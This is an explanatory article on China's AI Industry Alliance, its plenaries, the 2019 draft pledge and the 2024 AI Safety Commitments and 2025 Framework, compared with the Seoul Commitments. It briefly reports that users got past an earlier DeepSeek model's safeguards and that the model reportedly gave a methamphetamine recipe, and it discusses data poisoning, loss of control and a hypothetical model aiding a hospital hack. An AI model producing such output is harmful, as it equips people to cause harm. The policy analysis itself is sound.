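# China's AI Industry Alliance: its plenary meetings and the AI Safety Commitments

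## The alliance and its plenary meetings, 2017 to 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟) is an industry body whose members include China's largest technology companies, along with universities, state-owned enterprises and government institutes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a public research institution under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs its secretariat. The alliance writes technical specifications, tests and certifies AI products, publishes reports and drafts voluntary pledges for companies. It also holds numbered plenary meetings for all its members, where MIIT officials set out the ministry's priorities and the alliance presents new work. Foreign interest in the alliance has centred on the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies endorsed in December 2024.

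### Founding and membership

The State Council, China's cabinet, called for a national AI alliance in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. AIIA launched on 13 October that year. *China calls for AI alliance* (Cheng, 2017) names two of its state backers, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, and reports an initial membership of more than 240 companies and institutes. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) adds MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It identifies the formal founders as institutes working under these four bodies, including CAICT.

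CAICT has led the alliance in practice ever since, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The same people often hold posts in both. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, and a former MIIT vice minister, Wang Jiangping, chairs the alliance's Strategic Committee. MIIT oversees CAICT, which manages the alliance, so the organisation that companies join is private in form only. New America's *Translation* (2019) of an alliance document calls it "pseudo-official".

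Luong and Arnold examined the alliance's membership list as of March 2020. The alliance reported 630 members at the time of their study but listed only 567, made up of 28 vice-chairs, 189 board members and 350 ordinary members. Of those listed, 511 were companies, including 27 subsidiaries of foreign firms. The share of state-owned enterprises and government bodies rose with rank, from 9 percent of ordinary members to 19 percent of board members and nearly half of the vice-chairs.

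Luong and Arnold infer from this that the alliance probably follows the central government's priorities when these differ from what companies want. Most of their argument rests on who sits in the top tier, which is indirect evidence. A more telling example is that the alliance argued for AI chip standards led by authoritative third parties such as itself, rather than standards developed by private companies. Members can also benefit financially. The winner of the alliance's 2018 medical AI competition, a start-up called iDeepWise, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

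By February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, up from 10 groups in 2021.

### What happens at a plenary meeting

Those latest figures come from the annual report to the 16th plenary, held in Beijing on 3 February 2026. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), written for a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the meeting in detail. More than 300 delegates attended. A deputy director-general of MIIT's science and technology department spoke first, about policy and what the ministry wanted from the alliance. Yu Xiaohui then reviewed the year's technical trends and listed the alliance's tasks for 2026. The alliance announced a joint initiative on environmentally sustainable AI and released six pieces of work, a mix of research reports, guides and test systems. Wei Kai, who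 heads the alliance's general group, delivered the annual report, which listed 337 new members in 2025, 223 events, 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications. The meeting also took note of three new working groups.

Earlier plenaries may not all have followed this pattern, because in 2018 the alliance was less than half its later size and had fewer products to release.

If the numbering starts with the inauguration, the alliance held sixteen meetings in a little over eight years, or about two a year. Meetings have since become more frequent. The 17th plenary met in Wuhan on 9 April 2026, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), and the 18th met in Beijing on 18 August, according to the news feed of the brokerage Webull. For the years before 2024, the inauguration seems to be the only meeting of the whole alliance with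 a firm date in English-language sources, so the rest of the early sequence has to be inferred by counting back from later meetings.

The main reason is that the alliance publishes many readouts only as posts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. SESEC's account of the February meeting relies on one such post. General search engines index these posts poorly, and the accounts that publish them can delete them. Other events can also be mistaken for plenaries. SESEC's *AIIA Data Committee Convened First Plenary Meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that the alliance's Data Committee held its own "first plenary meeting" of the year on 23 March 2026, with some 150 participants. Lu's *AI Industry Project Exchange Meeting held in Xi'an* (2018), written for China Daily, covers a gathering in Xi'an on 5 and 6 December 2018 that founded only an investment and financing group.

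### Safety, security and anquan

Alliance documents are also difficult to read in English because the Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually refers to accidents and unintended harm, while security refers to attackers and threats to the state. Chinese writers often leave the distinction open.

The word anquan can cover a very wide range of topics. CAICT's white paper on AI anquan, which DigiChina translates as the "AI Security White Paper", uses the word for the harm that AI can do to networks and to "national societal security", and also for the use of AI as a tool for cybersecurity and public security. The paper covers whether AI systems behave as their designers intend alongside policing and censorship.

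Translators differ on how to render 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". New America printed "secure/safe", and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions comparable to foreign AI safety institutes, uses "safety/security" in titles. Others choose one word. *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), an English version of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, renders 算法安全 as "algorithmic security". A reader comparing that text with New America's could conclude that the regulators had dropped safety and kept security, although the Chinese word is the same in both. "AI Safety Commitments" could just as literally be translated as "AI Security Commitments", so the name alone doesn't show which risks the companies had in mind.

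### The draft Joint Pledge of 2019

AIIA made its first major attempt at a common promise on 31 May 2019, when it published a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline and invited comments until 30 June. "Self-discipline" (自律) is the usual Chinese term for rules that an industry sets for itself, normally under state oversight.

The draft has 18 articles in four chapters. The first four articles set out general aims: AI should respect human freedom and dignity, improve well-being, treat people fairly and avoid harm. Articles 5 to 9 contain the principles. Under Article 5, headed "secure/safe and controllable", signatories would evaluate risks throughout a system's life, make it resistant to tampering, and ensure that people can supervise it and promptly take over, to avoid "loss of system control". They would also make systems transparent and explainable (Article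 6), protect privacy (Article 7) and set clear lines of responsibility, with insurance to spread the cost of harm (Article 8). Under Article 9, on diversity and inclusion, developers would keep testing their algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, age, religion and other traits. The next five articles cover conduct, such as ethics reviews, work on standards, open-source sharing and retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

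The wording of Article 5 draws on remarks by Xi Jinping. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China must ensure "the security, reliability, and controllability" of AI. The pledge lists the same three qualities in the same order. A company that signed it would therefore have been endorsing a position the party leader had already set out.

The draft provides no way to check compliance. Signatories would "accept society's supervision" and gradually build up industry oversight, but they would not have to report to anyone, and the draft sets no deadlines or penalties. Article 18 leaves revision and interpretation to AIIA. New America's editors could not tell whether all members would be expected to sign. No final version or list of signatories seems to have surfaced since, so it is unclear whether the pledge ever took effect.

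### Did the pledge shape regulation?

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), also published by Carnegie, nevertheless gives the alliance's early work considerable weight. It reports that working groups under CAICT officials created an industry self-discipline pledge and made recommendations in 2019 and 2020, and that these "formed the foundation" of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that is right, voluntary AIIA pledges, including the 2024 commitments, are fair predictors of later law.

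Sheehan's study gives the history behind the claim, which involves a different pledge. In early 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee to look into AI and online content. CAICT led it, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee drafted a self-discipline pledge specifically for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, articles or products a user sees. Sheehan reports three promises from this pledge, two of which do not appear in the general draft of May 2019. The table compares both with the rules that took effect on 1 March 2022.

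| Subject | Committee's pledge, as Sheehan describes it | General draft, May 2019 | Recommendation-algorithm rules, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Protect it | Article 7 | Article 7 |
| Users' right to choose | Respect it | Absent | Article 17: users can switch recommendations off and delete their tags |
| "Positive" content | Spread a healthy online culture | Absent | Articles 6 and 11 |
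| Ethics review | Not reported | Article 10 | Article 7 |
| Transparency | Not reported | Article 6 | Articles 12 and 16 |
| Bias against groups | Not reported | Article 9 | Ban on discriminatory user tags dropped from the final text |

All three promises in the committee's pledge have a counterpart in the law. The general draft overlaps with the law mostly on matters that almost any AI ethics document of the period would have covered, and the regulators moved away from it on discrimination. The change from promise to rule is clearest in Article 17. A company that denies users the off switch and then refuses to correct the fault faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

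Matching wording does not prove that the 2022 rules came from the committee's work, though. In December 2019, while the committee was at work, the CAC issued its own rules on online content, which already told platforms to promote positive material and respect users' selections. The CAC had commissioned the committee, which may have repeated the regulator's own views. Other parts of the 2022 rules have nothing to do with AIIA. The protection for delivery workers in Article 20 followed a September 2020 magazine exposé about couriers and their apps. The ban on monopolistic conduct was added when the competition authority joined as a signatory. A legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had publicly called for a register of algorithms as early as 2016.

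The case is even weaker for deepfakes, where the committee mostly gathered examples from companies and worked on detection tools. Sheehan reports no draft obligations. The CAC required labels on fabricated video in November 2019, after a public outcry over a face-swapping app. The term regulators finally adopted, "deep synthesis", came from a report by the research arm of the technology company Tencent.

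Sheehan makes a more modest claim than Singer. He says the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules, and gave outsiders a preview of what was coming. That seems to fit the texts better than "foundation". An AIIA pledge can indicate what a regulator is thinking about, particularly when the regulator asked for the work, but it is a poor guide to what the final rules will contain.

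### Trustworthy AI

The later history of the committee's technical requirements is easier to trace than that of its pledge. By 2020 the alliance had turned the requirements into a certification for "trustworthy intelligent recommendation systems" in news, one of many certifications. CAICT had carried out third-party evaluations of AI since 2018, and together the two bodies came to assess products ranging from deep-learning software frameworks to turnstiles with facial recognition. A certificate does not give a company full legal protection, but according to Sheehan it gives some idea of where regulation is heading and helps to sell products to government buyers.

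In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the e-commerce company JD, gave "trustworthy" a fuller meaning in their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The white paper names stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. It aims to find ways to make AI controllable and reliable, transparent and explainable, protective of privacy, clear about responsibility, and diverse and tolerant. These are the principles of Articles 5 to 9 of the 2019 draft, in the same order. The white paper also takes up the idea of commercial AI insurance from Article 8. Whatever happened to the pledge itself, CAICT kept its content and tried to put it into engineering practice.

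The paper recommends practical methods such as federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many places without pooling the data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual's record. It also calls for more legislation and briefly recommends a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) describes the paper as China's first high-profile one on trustworthy AI and finds that it has much in common with foreign approaches. "Trustworthy" here chiefly meant that a commercial product should work reliably, treat users fairly and keep their data private. The certificates were not about AI that helps with weapons or resists its operators.

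He (2021), in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*, reported the paper's release at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China's largest annual AI event. CAICT did not launch it at a plenary meeting. According to the technology site BestHub, a successor by CAICT, Tsinghua University and the payments company Ant Group came out at the same conference on 7 July 2023. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022) covered trustworthiness and safety as part of a general survey of the field. None of the three has a documented link to a plenary. Before 2024, CAICT seems to have presented its best-known work on the subject at a larger public event, and the habit of presenting safety work at plenaries is hard to trace back that far.

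In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, the alliance founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee, whose name includes both English translations of the Chinese word anquan. Its head was Shi Lin, a CAICT director who had also led the Cyberspace Technical Committee. By December the committee was previewing an AI risk management framework, which it planned to develop during 2024.

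## The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024 the alliance launched a new pledge, the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), and this time published the names of the 17 companies that had endorsed it. The date comes from *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, CAICT drafted the text and released it through the alliance.

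It is unclear whether the launch took place at a plenary meeting. Neither Concordia AI nor CAICT mentions one, and Singer credits the announcement to CAICT without naming an event. A plenary may have been held in late December, but no source seems to confirm this or give the meeting's number or location.

The companies already had legal duties under rules from July 2023, which require developers of public chatbots and image generators to register with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, compares the process to licensing and says it includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024, which brought the total to 302. The commitments add voluntary promises, mostly about how a company organises its safety work, tests its models and protects its systems.

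### The signatories

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an English text in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the signatories under their registered names. Twelve are easy to recognise: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, the security company 360, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom (the latter through an AI subsidiary). The other five develop large models and have less familiar registered names. The table also shows which signatories signed the Seoul Commitments, a pledge that AI companies from several countries made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024.

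| Name in the English list | Familiar name | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | DeepSeek | Not signed |
| Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business | Not signed |
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai | Signed May 2024 |
| Shanghai Xiyu Technology | MiniMax | Joined February 2025 |
| Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | 01.AI | Joined February 2025 |

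ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is represented only by its cloud business, and the text does not specify whether the commitments bind the rest of the group.

Three well-known model developers, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Baichuan, are missing from the signatories. Moonshot's absence is the most surprising, because Singer names it alongside DeepSeek as a company whose reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1 at the time. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026, five more than in December 2024, but it is unclear whether any of these three had joined.

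### What the six commitments require

The preamble presents the commitments as industry self-regulation, "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders". Like the 2019 draft pledge, the text has no deadlines or penalties and names nobody to check compliance.

Commitment I, on organisation, requires a company to put a leader in charge of AI safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and manage risk throughout development and deployment, with clear processes for identifying and reducing it. The company must also define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text does not explain what a baseline is. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a cybersecurity news site's reprint of the revised version from July 2025, keeps this clause nearly unchanged. Its Chinese for "realistic" is 符合实际需求, literally "in line with actual needs". This is looser than the English, and a company could reasonably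 take it to include commercial needs.

The same commitment covers open-source releases, in which a company lets anyone download and run its model. The measures for these releases only have to be "appropriate" (相应, or "corresponding"), with no minimum. An outsider could check whether a company has announced a safety lead or team, but the baselines are harder to check because companies don't have to publish them.

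Commitment II covers testing. Companies promise to have specialists red-team their models (deliberately try to make them behave harmfully) before each release or update. For large models, they prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Most of these are things customers would want to work well. The commitment sets no pass mark and doesn't require companies to delay a model that does badly or to publish the results.

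Outsiders can still test a model once it is public. Singer recalls that users easily got around the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model, which reportedly supplied a recipe for methamphetamine. Such a failure is evidence of weak safeguards, but it can't show whether the company skipped its tests or ran them and released the model anyway.

Commitment III, on data security, is more specific. A company must have measures to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in the data used to train a model. It must encrypt operational data, control access to it, and prevent its models from revealing business secrets, private information or files users have uploaded. These requirements leave little to the company's judgement except the choice of technical measures. But almost all of this work happens inside the company, so an outsider would normally learn of a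 failure only from a leak or by getting a model to reveal something it shouldn't.

Commitment IV requires companies to monitor and protect the software and hardware on which AI systems run. They must carry out "regular and dynamic" penetration tests (simulated break-ins), report the weaknesses they find, and have an incident response plan that assigns responsibility. The text does not specify how often to run the tests or who should receive the reports. It is also unclear whose systems the commitment covers. For example, CAICT describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. When people used it to run DeepSeek's models, it left a network port open without requiring a login, so attackers could reach sensitive data or disrupt the service. Anyone who scans the internet can find a flaw like this, but Commitment IV probably does not make DeepSeek responsible for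 it.

Commitment V, on transparency, is the easiest promise to check because anyone can look for the documents it requires. A company must disclose its safety measures, describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and tell the public about potential risks. But a company could satisfy the commitment with very little disclosure. A general warning in a service agreement could count as informing the public, and companies need not disclose test results.

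In Commitment VI, companies promise to do "frontier" safety research. "Frontier" here refers to new areas of use, specifically agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (robots and other machines that AI controls). In English-language debates, "frontier risks" usually means severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The commitment also mentions "uncontrollable elements", which comes closest to this meaning, alongside bias and discrimination. Companies also promise to share their findings and to build AI that helps with society's most pressing problems. Outsiders can count a company's publications, but a single paper could be enough to keep the promise to share findings.

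### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The organisers had approached others before the summit, according to Singer. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit, in Paris.

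The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two parts that matter for the comparison: an introductory list of "current best practices" and eight numbered paragraphs. In the numbered paragraphs, companies promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks and to set thresholds at which such risks would be "deemed intolerable".

Much of the Seoul text's resemblance to the Chinese one is in its introductory list. Both texts include red teaming, research on risks and public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Both lists end with nearly the same aspiration, to help with the "world's greatest challenges" in the Seoul text and the "most pressing challenges faced by society" in the Chinese one. The Seoul text's numbered paragraphs overlap less with the Chinese text. Like the Chinese text's Commitment I, they call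 for assessing risk across a system's whole life and giving people clear responsibility for it, but the three paragraphs on thresholds have no counterpart.

| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones | Only models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| Red teaming | Before release or update, for no particular threat | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" |
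| Risk limits | "Realistic" baselines, which can stay private | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Nothing specific | A process set out in advance; in the extreme, no development or deployment |
| Data | Poisoning, encryption, access control | Absent |
| Infrastructure | Penetration tests and incident response | Safeguards against hackers and insiders who might steal model weights |
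| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" measures | Absent |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Absent | Tools that let users recognise it |

Singer describes the Chinese text as more comprehensive on the security of data and infrastructure. He is right about data, but on infrastructure each text covers something the other omits. The Chinese commitments, for example, never mention model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Singer also writes that both texts promise red teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text mentions severity.

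Under the Chinese text, a company could choose a baseline that works like a Seoul threshold. But the baseline need not concern severe harm, and the company need not publish it or decide beforehand what would happen if a model exceeded it.

### An example: a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a company trains a new model and finds that a person with modest skills can use it to break into a hospital's network.

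Under the AI Safety Commitments, the company must red-team the model before release. Cyberattacks are not among the priorities for testing, so the company might never test for this ability. If it finds it, Commitment I requires a process for reducing the risk. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, or watch for suspicious accounts. Under Commitment V, it would mention the danger in the model's documentation or service agreement. It could then release the model even if the safeguards worked badly, unless its own baseline ruled this out. Commitment IV wouldn't help the hospital, since it protects the systems that AI runs on rather than the targets of people who misuse AI.

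An open-source release would make matters worse because users can retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses, and the company cannot recall the copies. The text requires "appropriate" measures but doesn't rule out releasing the model.

A company that had signed the Seoul Commitments would have to do more beforehand. It would publish a threshold for severe risks, explain how it chose that threshold, and give examples of situations it would consider intolerable. It would then assess how close the new model came to the threshold. If the model crossed it, the company would have to bring the remaining risk back below the threshold before continuing, or withhold the model if it couldn't.

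The Seoul text still leaves much to the company's discretion. It does not name cyberattacks or any other specific danger, and the company chooses its own threshold, which it could set high enough for the hospital case to pass. A company with a less advanced model could argue that the commitments don't apply to it at all. In practice, though, outsiders would gain a published standard for judging the decision to release.

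That advantage disappears if the company never publishes a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the 20 companies that had signed at Seoul or later had published policies as of December 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) likewise found that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. At that point Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised thresholds, which DeepSeek and Alibaba had not, but none of the three had published a framework that outsiders could hold them to.

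### First readings in English

In an article published on 28 January 2025, while DeepSeek's newest model was attracting worldwide attention, Singer argued that Chinese and Western companies were converging on the same safeguards. He said the similar wording was good reason to think the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. He saw a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea, in the party's own language, before joining the international one. His example was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023.

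The argument that the Seoul Commitments inspired the Chinese ones is fairly strong, though the two texts mostly share what was described in Seoul as existing best practice, which CAICT could have found elsewhere. Based on this argument, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments in Paris, but this hope was only partly fulfilled. MiniMax and 01.AI signed shortly before the summit, but none of the larger companies did, and METR still counted 20 signatories at the end of the year.

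Singer also thought the commitments had the state's implicit backing through MIIT, though he cites no statement from the ministry. In spring 2025, Concordia AI called the commitments the "strongest collective position yet" on AI safety by Chinese industry. The 2019 draft was easy to surpass, but most of the country's leading developers did support the new text. Concordia AI noted that the commitments lack binding enforcement and that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds.

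It nevertheless took CAICT's intentions seriously, because CAICT had asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. A company would probably find it hard to ignore such a request from the body that certifies AI products. But this informal pressure works better for obtaining a report than for stopping the release of a profitable model.

### Why the text has no thresholds

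Singer suggests the omission could reflect economic priorities. The government wanted AI to support growth and was trying to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology sector during the Covid years. Red lines might have looked too restrictive.

The preamble to the commitments gives this some support, since it opens with AI's benefits and presents safety as a way to "support high-quality development". Elmgren and colleagues also conclude that safety at the frontier comes second to development and growth in Chinese policy, but Singer is one of the three, so their conclusion is not independent support.

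But the government was willing to restrict AI, since it required chatbots to register and pass content tests. Thresholds were also permissible, as Zhipu had accepted them in Seoul seven months earlier. In its request to signatories, CAICT encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI reports that the request also referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. In February 2025 CAICT became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

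Two more practical explanations seem at least as likely. The 17 signatories were a mixed group, and a threshold for catastrophic risk would have meant little to a telephone operator or a maker of facial recognition software. A text they could all accept was bound to be more general than one for frontier developers alone. Chinese companies may also have lacked the means to measure how close their models were to a threshold, which would have made thresholds of little use to them. Elmgren and colleagues describe Chinese work on evaluating frontier risks as much less developed than American and British work. They date a significant step forward only to July 2025, when the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework and test results.

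Singer's explanation, which he offers only as a possibility, may still be partly right. But it accounts better for the government's reluctance to impose red lines by law than for their absence from a voluntary text whose drafters soon pointed companies to foreign examples.

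## Follow-up to the commitments since 2025

After the launch, CAICT first collected the reports it had asked signatories to submit by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI said at the time that CAICT planned to turn the answers into industry-wide best practices. The results appeared in July.

### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT and the alliance opened a website for the commitments that month. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed what they had done, and the site presents 43 of their practices. These cover areas such as safety team structure, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

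Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the entries as brief summaries and finds them "relatively generic", with little detail on any individual company. The site also had fewer than the 108 entries it would have had if each of the 18 companies had reported one practice under each of the six commitments. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18, so readers can't tell from it which signatories didn't report any practices.

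The site also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They raised the total from 17 to 22, the number CAICT counted in January 2026, so Moonshot AI, StepFun and Baichuan had still not signed by then. At least four of the 22 disclosed nothing in July, though some of the new signatories may have joined too late to do so.

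In its January report, CAICT cites several signatories as examples of good practice but doesn't say whether the examples came from the disclosures. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and customer interfaces and runs penetration tests on both. China Mobile has an internal guide to AI risks in infrastructure and services. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI components for weaknesses. These practices are all relevant to the commitments, but CAICT doesn't say how many flaws iFlytek found or how quickly it fixed them.

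The report also advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they are willing to accept. Its example is OpenAI, and CAICT apparently had no Chinese example to cite a year after the commitments.

CAICT writes that developers across the industry struggle to turn abstract principles into practice and lack a common procedure for reporting and fixing problems. In large companies, it says, safety work usually belongs to one business unit, which has trouble coordinating the others. CAICT has begun work on an industry standard for risk management that would set requirements for organisation, process and risk control. If the standard is specific enough, it could give outsiders a firmer basis than Commitment I for judging a company.

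Nobody seems to have verified the companies' disclosures. In a July 2025 announcement, reprinted by Secrss (2025), CAICT promised to follow up through "disclosure" and "testing and verification". Six months later, a CAICT report still described checking whether companies' disclosures were true as something the industry could do in future.

### The Commitments Framework

The same announcement introduced a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Yu Xiaohui presented it on 26 July 2025 at a session of the Shanghai conference, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another government-affiliated think tank. The English title now includes both "security" and "safety", while the Chinese title keeps the single word anquan.

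The first five commitments are the same apart from small changes of wording. The other differences are in who launched the text and what it says about frontier research and international work.

| Subject | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Commitments Framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the pledge | The signatory companies | "Members of" CnAISDA |
| Companies listed with the text | 17 | None |
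| Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Companies assess them in agents and embodied AI | Absent |
| Misuse of AI | Absent | Companies assess it in "frontier fields" and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios" |
| International cooperation | Absent | New Commitment VII |

The promise on misuse is the most useful addition. In the earlier example of the attack on a hospital's network, a company following the Framework would have a reason to look for the danger and guard against it. But the text doesn't define "frontier fields" or "high-risk scenarios", and it still has no threshold at which a company must hold back a model. At the same session, Yu warned that people could misuse AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT may well have had these dangers in mind when it revised the text, but a company could adopt the Framework without agreeing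 that it covers them.

The removal of "uncontrollable elements" is harder to explain, because speakers at the same conference raised the danger of losing human control over AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that systems that control their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI considers the new Commitment VI broader than the old one, and the commitment's general promise to prevent risks in frontier fields could in principle cover loss of control. The drafters may only have wanted to avoid tying the clause to two technologies.

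CAICT's priorities suggest another explanation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a CAICT report from November 2025 that gives loss of control "medium-low priority", because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. An organisation with that view could easily have decided to use the space in the Framework for misuse instead. But the report came four months after the Framework, so it is only indirect evidence of what the drafters thought in July.

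Under Commitment VII, companies are to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of managing risk, and support public education and skills training. A company could satisfy most of it by sending a speaker to a conference and running a course. The commitment doesn't include letting foreign institutes test companies' models, which would be more demanding cooperation.

### Why the text carries CnAISDA's name

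CAICT founded CnAISDA together with CCID, Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three state-backed laboratories: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. No company was among the founders. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Some of its members evaluate AI models, but the association itself was not set up to do so.

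It does have official support. At the July session, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, said the institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks this support probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions of AI.

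That wish probably also explains why the Framework carries CnAISDA's name rather than the alliance's. CnAISDA hosted the session, whose audience included prominent foreign scientists, and an industry alliance, unlike CnAISDA, has no obvious counterpart abroad. The new commitment on international cooperation suits the same audience. CAICT lost little by the change, since the preamble names it as the organisation leading the work.

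CnAISDA's name adds diplomatic weight, but the association has few ways to make companies comply. It also had little visible effect on the content of the Framework, which omits the "early warning thresholds" in the association's founding document. A month before the conference, Carnegie had called it an early test of the association's influence in China, to be judged partly by whether concrete commitments followed, and by that measure the result was modest.

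### Did DeepSeek drop out?

Elmgren and colleagues call the Framework a "second round of commitments" and write that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from it. A reader of their article called this highly misleading. The reader said that the Framework was the alliance's plan for later work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

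The Framework contains seven commitments, which its preamble calls a "code of conduct". Five of them are nearly identical to commitments that companies had already signed. The Framework doesn't set out a schedule of tasks.

However, the reader has the better case on signatures. The published text lists no companies, so DeepSeek is absent from it in the same sense as Alibaba, Tencent and every other developer. The CnAISDA members that launched it were universities, laboratories and think tanks. Elmgren and colleagues don't say what they based their statement on. They may have known of a list or a ceremony that the announcement left out, but there is no sign of one in CAICT's later report, which attributes all 22 signatures to the December 2024 commitments and mentions the Framework separately.

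Concordia AI writes that the five newcomers joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. It also presents them as part of the update, which could give the impression that companies had signed the new version, but nothing here suggests that DeepSeek withdrew. CAICT's report doesn't establish whether DeepSeek was among the 18 companies that made disclosures in July.

The lack of signatures matters more for the Framework than for DeepSeek. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the Framework into practice, so it evidently expected the existing signatories to follow the new text. But no named company has publicly accepted the promise to prevent misuse or the one on international cooperation, so a signatory that ignored either could fairly say it had never agreed to it.

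### Evidence on compliance

In late 2025, Elmgren et al. and METR found no published safety framework from any of the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, appears to contradict them in a November 2025 table, which lists Zhipu's framework as published, with "implementation in progress".

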